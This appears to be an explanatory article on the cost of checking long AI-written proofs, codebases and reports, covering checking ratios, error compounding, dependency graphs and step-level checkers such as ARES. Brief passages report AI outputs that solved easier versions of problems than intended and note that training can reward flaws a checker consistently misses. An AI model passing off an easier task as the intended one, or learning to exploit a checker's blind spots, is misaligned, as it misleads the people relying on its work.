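# Checking long AI outputs: the cost of verifying proofs, codebases and research reports

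## What it means to check a long AI output

Checking an AI output means deciding whether it is correct, or correct enough to use. When language models mostly produced short answers, such as a number, a multiple-choice letter or a twenty-line function, checking was the easy part of evaluating them. Models now also write proofs of hundreds of pages, software changes of thousands of lines, and research reports that would take a specialist weeks. Checking one of these in full can take about as long as producing it.

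Suppose a team has 40 reviewer hours a week and receives 100 outputs a week. If a careful check takes 15 minutes, the team can check all of them in 25 hours. As outputs get longer, each check takes more time, even if the reviewers work at the same speed and the quality of the outputs stays the same. The team can check 40 outputs a week at one hour each, five at eight hours each, and one at 40 hours. Checking all 100 at 40 hours each would take 100 full-time reviewers.

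Current models are already near the long end of that range. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, in November 2026 results from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this length as the one at which a model succeeds half the time, so about half the outputs in a batch at that length would be failures.

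Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, describes the mismatch in similar round numbers, with an AI system drafting fifty research papers in the few hours a careful reader needs to evaluate one. Monperrus expects that reviewers under this load will eventually approve whatever they receive, and concludes that people should stop doing the checking. The mismatch exists regardless of how accurate AI checkers are, but whether people should stop checking depends on that accuracy.

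### Why evaluators could count on cheap checks

Evaluation has mostly relied on tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to find. Solving a Sudoku takes many trials, but anyone can confirm a finished grid by checking its rows, columns and boxes. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the more extreme example of factoring the product of two 1000-digit primes. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed pair takes a split second.

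The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* explains that evaluators can make answers easier to check than to produce by doing some work in advance. An answer key lets them check a competition mathematics answer at a glance, when they might otherwise have to solve the problem again. Similarly, a thorough set of test cases lets them check a stranger's code in seconds instead of reading through it, which is tedious. The key or tests only have to be made once, and grading each later submission from any model then takes almost no effort. Most popular AI benchmarks work this way.

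Models now score close to the maximum on some of the hardest tests of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with definite answers. That leaves little room for a better model to score higher. Evaluators who want to learn more have to use longer, more open-ended tasks, which usually have no answer key.

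### Why long outputs are different

Making an answer key requires someone to have already done the task, and nobody has when the output is a new proof, a change to a company's own software or a report on a previously open question.

Long outputs also lack a single check that exposes every mistake. If someone proposes the wrong factors of a number, multiplying them gives the wrong product. But a false step in a proof can leave the conclusion unchanged, and the conclusion may even be true. The reader therefore has to go through the steps, and checking starts to resemble doing the work. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* notes that following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

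Research reports are especially hard to check. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *VeriHarness* that checking one may require tracing claims to their sources, recomputing quantities and interpreting requirements spread over several files. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, attributes much of the effort to prose itself. An argument is a network of claims, evidence and assumptions, but a paper presents it in a linear order. The reviewer has to rebuild the network before judging whether any claim has the support it needs, and every later reader who wants to verify the paper has to rebuild it again.

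Judging a long output by its visible results can miss serious faults. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build but which a layperson can quickly see is working. A few minutes of clicking will not reveal whether the site leaks private messages or loses data under heavy load, which are the faults a code reviewer would look for.

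Another shortcut is to have the model do the task several times and trust whatever the attempts agree on. Zhang and colleagues examined this using ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at each of a set of professional tasks from banking, law and consulting. Of the values on which all ten attempts agreed, 34% were wrong. Agreement is a poor substitute for checking the source because attempts by the same model can share a misreading.

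### The basic terms

In the table, a "unit" is a piece of an output that a checker judges at one time, such as a proof step, a function or a factual claim.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification cost | The time, money or computing needed to decide whether an output is correct | A mathematician needs eight hours to check a proof |
| Checking ratio | Verification cost divided by the cost of producing the output, both in the same unit of measurement | $800 of review on a proof that cost $200 to produce gives a ratio of 4 |
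| False acceptance | Passing a flawed output | A reviewer approves a software change that deletes customer records |
| False rejection | Failing a sound output | A grader marks a correct proof wrong because its method is unfamiliar |
| Residual error rate | The share of units or outputs still wrong after checking and correction | Ten of 100 citations are wrong, the checker fixes seven, and 3% remain wrong |
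| Spot-checking | Checking some units of an output, or some outputs of a batch, and inferring the state of the rest | An editor looks up 20 of a report's 200 citations |
| Partial verification | Any check that covers only some parts or some properties of an output | A program passes its tests, and nobody examines its security |

The checking ratio can rise without checking becoming any slower, because it also rises when the output becomes cheaper to produce. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI agent for open mathematical problems that cost more than $200 per attempted problem. To use illustrative hours and rates, if a mathematician charging $100 an hour spends eight hours checking one of its proofs, the ratio is about 4. If another mathematician at the same rate had taken 80 hours to write that proof, the ratio would be 0.1, even though the review would still take eight hours. Ma argues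 that the labour of writing a plausible paper used to protect peer review by keeping many unreliable papers from reaching a reviewer.

A similar ratio already exists for software. The post *please measure verification burden* compares the effort of proving a program correct with the effort of writing it. For seL4, an operating-system kernel that its developers proved correct, the proofs took about 20 person-years and the programming about four, a ratio of about five.

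The false acceptance rate, which is the share of flawed outputs that a checker passes, is easy to confuse with the residual error rate, which is the share of accepted outputs that are flawed. The residual error rate depends on both the checker and how many outputs were flawed to begin with. Suppose a checker passes 30% of flawed outputs and fails 10% of sound ones. In a batch of 100 with ten flawed outputs, the checker passes three flawed and 81 sound ones, so just under 4% of the accepted outputs are flawed. If 50 of the 100 are flawed, the same checker passes 15 flawed and 45 sound ones, so 25% of the accepted outputs are flawed.

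Spot-checking means verifying part of an output and inferring the quality of the rest. If the editor picks the 20 citations at random, the result is evidence about the other 180. Passing a test suite doesn't provide this kind of evidence about security, because nobody chose the tested properties at random from all the properties that matter. Quick checks of this second kind are still worth running. *Automation and Validation* (2025) gives the example of confirming that a transaction's inputs equal its outputs, which is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. Another example is checking whether a stretch of DNA is an open reading frame, meaning that it could code for a protein. A candidate can have a suitable length and the right signals at both ends, yet fail because of a stop signal in the middle, which takes a longer scan to find. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026)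 uses candidates like this.

### Finding an error and showing that there is none

A checker can reject a long output after finding one fatal error, meaning an error that makes the whole output fail. Accepting the output takes much more work, because the checker must rule out fatal errors everywhere in it.

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike uses the example of a model that writes an entire codebase. People would struggle to evaluate the code reliably because subtle bugs could be anywhere in it. If a second model points to a suspected bug, checking whether it is real is much easier than finding it would have been. This makes AI systems useful for finding errors, but less useful for showing that none remain. When the second model stops reporting bugs, the code may have none left, or it may still have bugs that the model can't detect.

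The fewer errors a proof has, the more of it a reader must check to reach a correct verdict. Suppose a proof has 200 steps, the errors fall at random places, and a reader who goes through the steps in order recognises every error on reaching it. With nine errors, the reader meets the first after about 20 steps on average. With one error, it takes about 100. With none, the reader has to finish all 200. Rejecting bad work therefore takes less checking than accepting good work, and as models make fewer errors, the average amount of checking needed for a correct verdict goes up. Stopping early risks accepting a flawed proof. If there is one error, a reader who checks 20 of the 200 steps at random has only a 10% chance of finding it.

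A full check also has to cover whether the output answers the intended question. In the evaluation of ProofCouncil on open questions, two outputs solved easier interpretations of the problems than the ones intended, so a reader could confirm every step of such a proof and still be wrong to accept it.

Someone who commissions work that is hard to check can send it back and ask for a clearer version, or for one that a program can check, such as a formal proof. This is often sensible, and where it works it greatly reduces the effort of checking every part. But a clearer version of a 200-step proof still has 200 steps to check, and for a market forecast or a choice of research method there may be no version that a program can check.

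### What the check is for

How much checking is enough and which mistakes matter most depend on how the verdict will be used. Evaluators use checks to score a model, to decide whether to accept a particular output, or to provide a training signal.

Scoring a model is the use of checking that tolerates the most error. The evaluator wants an average over many outputs, so checking a random sample is enough, and occasional wrong verdicts need not spoil the result. Suppose 60% of a model's outputs are sound, and the checker again passes 30% of flawed outputs and fails 10% of sound ones. The measured pass rate will be 66%, and an evaluator who knows both error rates can use them to recover the true 60%. Comparisons become misleading when the checker's error rates differ between models. If a second model is also right 60% of the time but its failures are more convincing, so that half of them pass,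 its measured rate is 74%. It appears eight points better than the first model because its mistakes are harder to spot.

Someone who has to accept or reject a single proof, or a single change to a payment system, can't rely on averages. A false rejection usually leads to another attempt or a second opinion. A false acceptance lets a hidden error through, and the damage can grow if later work builds on the output. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes this happening in AI systems that prove theorems by accumulating intermediate results, where a weak checker lets false results pile up and ruin the run. It proposes that the checker reject as large a share of invalid solutions as possible while rejecting no more than a small fixed share of valid ones. How small that share should be, and how much checking is worth doing, depend on how much work another attempt takes.

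Training needs far more verdicts than either of the other uses. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens the behaviour behind the attempts that score well. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists the properties that make a task suitable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the verdicts have little noise, and better solutions score higher. Scattered mistakes by the checker slow learning. Consistently accepting the same flaw does more damage, because training rewards the flaw and the model learns to produce more of it. An error rate that an evaluator could correct for when scoring a model may therefore be unacceptable in a training signal.

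The need for quick checks has also shaped what models are good at. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where programs can check solutions automatically, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. According to MIT Sloan, businesses have so far adopted AI mostly for work that people can check quickly, such as summaries, images and code, and checking will become harder as the systems take on longer tasks with more at stake.

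## Estimating what a full check would cost

Before starting on a long output, a checker needs a rough estimate of what checking all of it would cost. If that exceeds the budget, it is better to know before starting, when the checker can still sample the output or send it back for a clearer version, than after spending a week on the first third.

*Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that the time needed to check a result depends on how new the work is, what evidence there is to check it against, how well the researcher knows the field, and how much is at stake if the result is wrong. Page count is a poor guide, because ten pages in an unfamiliar field can take longer to check than fifty pages of routine calculation.

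### What takes the time

According to Ma, a reviewer checking a scientific paper identifies the central claims, finds the evidence for each, works out the assumptions (including unstated ones), checks that the evidence supports the claims, and judges whether the methods suit the question. The reviewer must also track limitations, since a caveat in one paragraph may undercut a claim ten pages later.

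Ma argues that checking validity, meaning whether the evidence and reasoning support the claims, takes most of the effort. A reviewer can often form a first view of a paper's novelty and significance from the abstract, a figure and a sense of the field, but to check validity they have to follow the argument through nearly every item on the list.

The table adapts this breakdown to proofs and software as well as papers.

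| Component | What mainly drives its cost | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the claim | Unfamiliarity | Time spent on definitions and background until the checker can restate the claim |
| Reconstructing the reasoning | Length, and gaps in the presentation | Number of steps times the average time in a short trial |
| Checking dependencies | Number of outside results, sources or software libraries used | Number of items times the time to look one up |
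| Rerunning computations | Machine time, and the state of the code | Run the smallest computation first and scale up |
| Judging significance | Unfamiliarity | Time to search earlier work or consult a specialist |

A checker new to the material also takes longer per step, which raises the time in every row. Checking time can grow faster than length when distant parts of an output interact. In a well-organised proof, each step uses a few earlier ones, so doubling the steps roughly doubles the work. In a program where many functions change the same data, a checker may have to consider combinations of functions, and doubling the number of functions roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs.

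### Making the estimate

A checker can get a usable figure in an hour or two of extra work:

1. Write down what will count as "checked".
2. Count the steps, the outside results and the computations.
3. Pick about ten steps at random and check them properly, with a clock running. The opening pages are often easier than the middle, so timing those alone would give too low a figure.
4. Multiply the average times by the counts, and add the time for learning the background and judging significance.
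5. Add an allowance for asking questions and rechecking corrected passages.

For example, a proof might have 200 steps, 15 cited results and two computer scripts. The checker expects to spend six hours on the background. The ten trial steps took 12 minutes each on average, so all 200 should take 40 hours. Looking up the cited results at 40 minutes each should take ten hours, reading the scripts four, and judging whether the result is new two. The total is 62 expert hours, or about 78 with a quarter added for questions and corrections. The scripts also need nine hours of machine time, which the checker records separately.

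If the proof had twice as many steps and citations, the check would take 112 hours instead of 62. A checker from another field might need 30 hours of background reading, 20 minutes per step, an hour per cited result and six hours to judge novelty. For the original 200 steps, that comes to about 122 hours, so in this example using a checker from another field adds more time than doubling the length of the proof.

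These figures are rough. If the ten trial times have a standard deviation of 12 minutes, the standard error of their average is nearly four minutes, which adds up to about 13 hours over 200 steps. A sample of ten steps may also miss the one that takes two days. The checker should quote a range and revise it after the first 50 steps.

Review times measured on similar work are a useful comparison. In *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI evaluation of models on professional tasks, experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's deliverable, at an estimated cost of $86. Task-monitoring software recorded the times, so they don't depend on the experts' memories. But the experts were grading the work, and someone who has to sign off on it may need longer.

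### Recording the checking ratio

The two figures in a checking ratio have to cover the same job. Expert hours, computing and calendar time should be listed separately, because an expert hour costs far more than an hour of waiting for a model, and calendar time includes weekends and queues. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), on measuring the time that AI saves, recommends reporting the model's running cost in money, in its own column beside checking time and repairs.

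The ratio of checking cost to production cost should include failed attempts. Suppose an AI agent spends $200 per attempt and succeeds on the fifth, for a total of $1,000. If checking the successful output costs $800 and rejecting the four failures takes $100 of expert time each, checking costs $1,200 and the ratio is 1.2. Counting only the successful attempt would give a ratio of 4.

The record also needs a stated end point, because ratios with different end points can't be compared. "One specialist read every step and has no open questions" describes a different job from "two referees recommended publication" or "a proof checker accepted it".

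The average ratio of checking time to production time across several projects depends on how it is calculated. Suppose one project took 10 hours to produce and 40 to check, and another took 100 to produce and 20 to check. Their ratios are 4 and 0.2, which average 2.1, but dividing total checking time by total production time gives 0.55. *Counting the Bandages* therefore asks authors to state which summary they use and which tasks and workers it covers.

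One proof engineer has proposed that researchers who use AI to prove programs correct should publish a "verification burden" with each result:

**verification burden = cost of proving the program correct ÷ cost of writing the program**

The effort of writing covers producing a program that passes basic tests, and the effort of proving includes failed and repaired proofs. If a model uses 100 tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) on the program and 1,000 on the proof, the burden is 10. The seL4 figure of about five is the same ratio in person-years. Under the proposal, anyone reporting a burden would also state the model, the tools and the spread across tasks, with the median as the headline number. The engineer expects the burden to vary three- to tenfold among problems in one application area, and ten- to a hundredfold between areas, but this is a guess based on experience.

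The verification burden is a special case of the checking ratio. It measures the effort of constructing a proof, which may be needed only once. Running a proof checker on the finished proof usually takes little effort, so a customer who receives the program with its proof may face a much lower ratio. The customer still has to check that the formal statement describes what the program should do, and the formula leaves out that work. Later changes to the program may also require repairs to the proof.

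The ratio doesn't show whether using the model was worthwhile. For that, *GDPval* adds the cost of running the model, the cost of review and the cost of having a person redo the work when the model's version isn't good enough. If the model's version is good enough with probability w, using it saves money when

**model cost + review cost < w × cost of doing the task by hand**

If a review costs $86, the model costs almost nothing and it succeeds half the time, using the model saves money only when the task would cost more than $172 by hand. The formula assumes that the reviewer always recognises a bad output.

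The time lost to missed errors can easily exceed the time saved on review. In one experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, trusting drafts too readily saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later. This lighter review missed 0.225 defects per draft, and the experiment's instructions assumed that each missed defect would take 600 minutes. If each had taken less than about 95 minutes, the lighter review would have saved time overall.

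### A project that logged its time

Few projects record enough to calculate a checking ratio, but *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) comes closer than most. AdaBoost is a machine-learning algorithm that combines many weak classification rules. After each round, it gives more weight to the training examples that the latest rule got wrong. In 2012, Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies asked whether a standard version of the algorithm always ends up repeating a finite cycle of weights.

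Wang's paper gives a counterexample with 2,500 training examples. It combines two small systems that approach the same repeating pattern at different speeds, and each update goes to one of them. The ratio of the logarithms of those speeds is irrational, so the share of updates that go to the first system tends to an irrational number, about 0.4026. A finite cycle would make that share rational, so the weights never settle into one.

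GPT-5.4 Pro produced the main technical arguments, and Claude Opus 4.6 summarised attempts and suggested directions. Wang chose which directions to pursue and checked the result. The log covers GPT-5.4 Pro's response time:

| Activity | Prompts | Model time | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration and failed attempts | 45 | 18 h 53 min | 29% |
| Construction and refinement | 67 | 32 h 41 min | 51% |
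| Verification | 21 | 12 h 30 min | 20% |
| Total | 133 | 64 h 5 min | 100% |

Dividing verification by the other two activities gives a ratio of 0.24. Leaving out exploration and failed attempts would raise it to 0.38. By either measure, checking seems to have taken relatively little work, but both ratios cover only the work done by the model.

Verification took more than a month of calendar time, over twice as long as the roughly two weeks spent producing the solution with the models. Wang calls the human review "extremely tedious". The argument was long and intricate, and the models' write-up had gaps and ambiguities. Asking the models to criticise the solution reduced false claims of correctness but didn't catch every error. The paper doesn't report the total hours people spent directing the models or reviewing their work, so the ratio in expert hours is unknown.

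The log also leaves out all use of Claude and the later work with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and nobody independently rechecked the sorting of conversations into activities. Some of the construction time went into turning the first candidate into a statement that software could check, which could reasonably count as verification. Wang estimates that the logged responses would have cost about $1,246 at the developer's prices. At the same rate, the verification responses account for about $243, and a few hours of a specialist's time could cost more than that.

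The later work shows how extra effort in production can reduce checking. It cut the counterexample from 10<sup>30</sup> training examples to 2,500 and halved the number of regions that needed checking. This helps future readers, but a fair record would count the time spent on these changes as part of production.

Wang still considers reviewing the proof far less work than finding it unaided, since the problem had been open for nearly 15 years. Checking an AI's output can therefore take more work than producing it, even when the whole project takes much less work than it would have without AI.

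### Will checking stay expensive?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the gap between production and checking will widen. Their economic model gives each task two costs:

**cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)**

**cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback time ÷ expert's experience**

Feedback time is how long it takes to learn the true outcome. It is milliseconds for an error caught by a compiler (the program that translates code for a machine) and years for a venture capital investment. Doubling computing power halves the compiler's feedback time but doesn't change the investment's. Hiring a more experienced expert may not make the check cheaper, because wages can rise faster than experience. If an expert with four times the experience works four times as fast but charges eight times as much per hour,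 the check costs twice as much.

Catalini and colleagues also expect experience to become scarcer, because people learn to check work partly by doing that work themselves, and AI is taking over entry-level tasks. They cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That figure measures employment, and the effect on the future supply of expert checkers is still a prediction.

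The cost to verify in the formula includes both review time and the expert's risk while an error could still be hidden. A market forecast might take two hours to read and three years to prove right or wrong. The formula helps explain why few people would guarantee such a forecast, but it can't predict how many hours a reviewer will need.

Catalini and colleagues partly avoid the objection that AI and other software can do the checking too, because their model defines verification as human work. Once a check becomes measurable, as with a unit test (a small automatic test of one piece of code), they reclassify it as execution, which machines can do. The model doesn't measure how much verification is left for humans, which is the practical question.

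They also consider AI checkers, setting the cost to verify at the lower of the human and machine costs. They object that a checker with the same blind spots as the producer will approve the same mistakes, so checking appears to keep up while hidden errors accumulate. This is a serious concern when the producer and checker are similar language models, but much less of one when the checker is software that recomputes a result by exact arithmetic.

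The AdaBoost project used both kinds of checking. Its software followed the algorithm through 140 updates and confirmed at each one that the selected rule beat 15 alternatives, so reviewers didn't have to make those 2,100 comparisons by hand. People still had to check that the software tested the right statements and that those statements implied the theorem. Even with the software's help, the proof took longer to check than to produce, although Catalini and colleagues list new mathematical proofs among the outputs that are easy to verify.

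Automation can therefore greatly reduce the work of checking while the checking ratio keeps rising. In the 62-hour example, automating all 40 hours of step-by-step checking would leave 22 hours. If the cost of production fell to a tenth over the same period, the ratio would be about 3.5 times its previous value. AI systems could also reduce the remaining 22 hours by explaining background and looking up cited results. How much of that work a checker can safely hand over depends on how often the AI system misses errors, and on whether it misses the same ones as the model that wrote the proof.

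## Dividing an output into parts and seeing how errors add up

The 62-hour estimate for checking a proof started from a count of 200 steps, but proofs rarely come with numbered steps, and one reader might count 60 where another counts 600. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as one unit for checking. That choice affects how much work each judgement takes, how useful the judgement is, and how to calculate the chance that the whole output is right.

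### Choosing the checking unit

A small unit is quick to judge, but the checker may need information from elsewhere in the output. A large unit contains more of that information, but it takes longer to judge, and a verdict such as "there is a mistake somewhere in section 4" leaves much of the work undone. These are reasonable starting points:

| Output | Possible units | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
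| Proof | Step, lemma (an intermediate result) | A lemma with all its assumptions, split into steps where the argument is hard |
| Code change | Function, file, behaviour | All the edits that together change one behaviour |
| Report | Claim, citation, table, experiment | A claim with its date, scope and source; a whole table or experiment if one method produced all its figures |

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) compared checking proofs whole with checking them step by step, using 21 proofs that experts had already judged. An AI checker that read each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten flawed ones. Working step by step, it caught all ten but also rejected three of the 11 valid proofs. In one of these, the author had assumed that a group was linear, as specialists in the area do by convention, and the checker couldn't find that assumption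 in the text.

One way to keep the context is to write it into each unit. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite proofs as modules, each with its premises, argument and conclusion. On 16 refereed research proofs, checking the modules separately found 66% of the known errors, while reading each proof whole found 54%. With both methods, about a quarter of the reported errors were false alarms. A separate test used a smaller model on 100 papers whose authors had later corrected errors. Checking by module still missed roughly 40% of the known errors in those papers after eight runs.

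In code, edits that look separate may only work together. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one edit replaces the option "local" with "sqlite" in a list, and another makes the same change to the program's default setting. With only one edit in place, the default is an option that doesn't exist, and the program fails to load. The two edits therefore belong in one unit, while an unrelated change to the program's logging can be in another. When Jiang and colleagues ran four existing splitting methods on 131 patches written by an AI agent, between 20.6% and 37.4% of the resulting sequences included a version that wouldn't run.

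For reports, *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If this is shortened to "France has a population of 64.5 million", it could fail when checked against a source that includes the overseas departments. But if the whole sentence is one unit, a wrong year makes the entire claim wrong. *TriQua* keeps the sentence together and marks the population, the year and the exclusion separately. The benefit was modest. On 157 biographies, its scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.085 and 0.090 for two earlier methods.

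Splitting an output into smaller parts doesn't reliably help. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that the effect varies with the length of the text and the strength of the checker. It is worth trying two part sizes on a few pages before choosing one.

### Fatal errors and errors that average out

A report with six wrong citations out of 200 is 97% accurate on citations and probably still useful, but a proof with six wrong steps out of 200 fails unless someone can repair them. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a collection of AI-written solutions to competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only four of its 72 solutions entirely right.

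Many outputs contain both kinds of unit. A report recommending a new factory might have 200 background citations and one demand forecast on which the recommendation depends. If only the forecast were wrong, 99.5% of the units would still be correct. The checker can ask of each unit whether the conclusion would still hold if that unit were false. The checker can then report an error rate for the units whose errors average out and a pass or fail for the rest.

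An average also depends on the choice of unit. Suppose a text says that France is in Europe and then gives the population sentence with the wrong year. The text is 50% correct if scored by sentence, but 75% correct if scored by separate facts (location, population, year and exclusion). Error rates are comparable only if they are based on the same unit.

### The chance that a whole chain is sound

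Suppose that each step of a proof has a chance p of being wrong, that errors are independent, and that the proof needs every step. One step is sound with probability 1 − p, two steps with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and so on:

**chance that all n steps are sound = (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>**

With 99.9% reliability per step, p is 0.001, and a proof of 1,000 steps is sound with probability 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%.

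| Reliability per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The 37% recurs because the chance of an error-free output depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of errors. When p is small, the formula is very close to e<sup>−np</sup>, so an output with one expected error has about a 37% chance of containing none. For a 1,000-step output to have a 90% chance of containing no errors, the error rate has to be about one in 9,500 steps.

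The error rate and the number of parts must refer to the same unit. If the 1,000 steps form 100 lemmas of ten steps each, the chance that a lemma contains an error is about 1%, and the whole proof still has a 37% chance of being sound. Combining the 0.1% rate for steps with the count of 100 lemmas would wrongly give 90%.

### Clustered errors and repairs

Errors often come in groups, for example when an author misunderstands a definition and uses it five times. For the same average error rate, clustering makes an error-free output more likely. If 1,000-step proofs average one error each but errors come in groups of five, there is one group for every five proofs on average, and about 82% of proofs have no errors. The flawed ones average about 5.5 errors each, so a checker who finds one error should expect more.

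Real clustering may be weaker than this. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that models made an error on 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and on 8.9% of steps that followed an error. If those rates held throughout a 100-step chain, the chance of no errors would be 4.3%, compared with 3.5% for independent errors at the same average rate.

The error rate can also rise as the work goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of its long agent runs to 0.44 in the last third. An error rate measured on the opening pages of an output may therefore be lower than the rate in the rest.

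Repairing errors during a run can make a clean result much more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models a clean run as having a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a run carrying an error as having a 5% chance of failing for good at each step. After 100 steps, about 5% of runs are clean without repairs, compared with about 60% if the agent has a 25% chance per step of repairing an error.

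Those rates are invented, and agents may be much worse at noticing their errors. Wang and colleagues also used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs. In 72%, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. But the sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents repair an error and then succeed.

A checker or author can also repair errors afterwards. If 90% of the errors in the 1,000-step proof have a local fix, the rate of fatal errors falls from 0.1% to 0.01% per step, and the chance that the proof contains none rises from 37% to 90%.

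### How one wrong lemma spreads

Whether an error has a local fix depends partly on what rests on it. A dependency graph records which units use which others. Suppose a short paper has this structure:

- Lemma A uses only the definitions.
- Lemma B uses Lemma A.
- Lemma C uses only the definitions.
- The main theorem uses Lemmas B and C.
- A corollary uses Lemma C.

If Lemma A is false, Lemma B loses its support, even if every line of its own argument is correct. The main theorem then loses its support too, but Lemma C and the corollary are unaffected. If the error were in Lemma C instead, the theorem and the corollary would lose their support, and Lemmas A and B would be unaffected.

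A result that loses its support may still be true. Lemma B may have another proof, or a weaker version of Lemma A may be enough. In the papers that Barkallah and colleagues collected, one author corrected a lemma and left the main results unchanged. Another reported that the proof of a lemma was wrong and that it was now unknown whether the main result was true.

Errors can also spread between papers. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error in a construction that two of them had borrowed, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026).

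A checker can judge each unit as if the results it cites were correct, then use the dependency graph to find everything that depends on a failed unit. The graph must have no loops. If Lemma A used Lemma B and Lemma B used Lemma A, both could pass this check without either being proved.

### ARES: judging each step on sound premises

AI checkers struggle with this separation. A checker that sees all the earlier steps may accept a later step because it follows from an incorrect one. To prevent this, *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARES, a method that judges each step using only premises that have already passed. ARES uses an entailment model, a language model that estimates the probability that a set of premises implies a claim.

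1. Start with the given facts, which someone must have checked separately.
2. Ask the entailment model how likely it is that these facts imply the first step.
3. Keep the step as a premise with that probability, and otherwise discard it.
4. Judge the next step on the premises that remain, and continue to the end.
5. Repeat the whole pass many times, and average the probabilities for each step.

Suppose the first step gets a probability of 90%, and the second gets 95% when the first is among the premises and 10% when it isn't. The second step's score is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865. ARES flags steps whose scores fall below a threshold chosen on labelled examples.

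The method comes with a guarantee about the number of passes. For m steps, all the averages will be within ε of their exact values with probability at least 1 − δ if

**number of passes ≥ ln(2m/δ) ÷ (2ε²)**

Estimating to within 0.1 with 90% probability takes 265 passes for ten steps and 496 passes for 1,000 steps. Each pass covers every step, so the longer chain could need almost half a million judgements. In the tests, reusing repeated judgements cut the number by at least two-thirds.

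The guarantee covers only sampling error. The "exact value" is the score that the entailment model would give after unlimited passes. If the model assigns a high probability to a false inference, more passes only make the estimate of the wrong score more precise.

The table gives results with GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model. The measure, macro-F1, combines missed errors and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.

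| Test | ARES | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial logic chains | 90.3 | 62.8 |
| Recipes with a missing ingredient | 63.3 | 58.9 |
| DeltaBench (long model-written reasoning) | 70.8 | 69.9 |
| PRMBench (mathematical reasoning) | 64.0 | 64.3 |

ARES did best on the artificial chains, where a missing rule undermines every later step. It had little or no advantage on the more natural reasoning in DeltaBench and PRMBench. The paper attributes this to errors spreading less in those datasets and to labels that don't always mark the steps an error affects.

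The score depended heavily on the entailment model. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, which often accepted whatever step came next, it fell to 72.3 on the artificial chains and 49.8 on DeltaBench, where judging each step against the given facts scored 57.9. Both models are weak by current standards, so newer ones may do better. ARES also needs someone to divide the argument into claims first, and it can't locate an error within a claim.

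### Errors that lie in no unit

An output can be wrong as a whole even when every part passes its own check. In software, this can happen where one function passes its result to another. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small library for managing lists, in which each function has a contract stating what must be true before it is called and what will be true afterwards. The function that counts the items requires a list short enough for the count to fit in an ordinary integer. The original contracts for adding and removing items guaranteed a valid list but did not specify its length, so they did not guarantee that the counting function could accept it.

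Each function provably met its contract, but the contracts could not be used to prove that a program could safely add two items, remove one and count the rest. Specifying in the contracts exactly which list each function returns solved this. Li and colleagues built a system that checks such sequences of calls and used it on seven collections of code with 259 functions in total. People still had to review whether the contracts and permitted sequences matched the requirements, which took up to eight hours per collection.

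Definitions can also change between units. One table in a report might count customers who bought something in the past year, and another might count those who bought something in the past month. Both tables can be correct while a growth rate calculated from them is meaningless. Listing the important terms and comparing how each unit uses them is a separate task, and it should have its own line in the estimate.

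True statements can also mislead because of their order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, rearranged the events in accurate story summaries so that they implied false causes. They measured how often a checker scored an accurate summary above a rearranged one, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o-mini did so 50.5% of the time when it checked fact by fact and 64.2% when it read the whole summary, so it is useful to do some reading in larger units even after every fact has passed.

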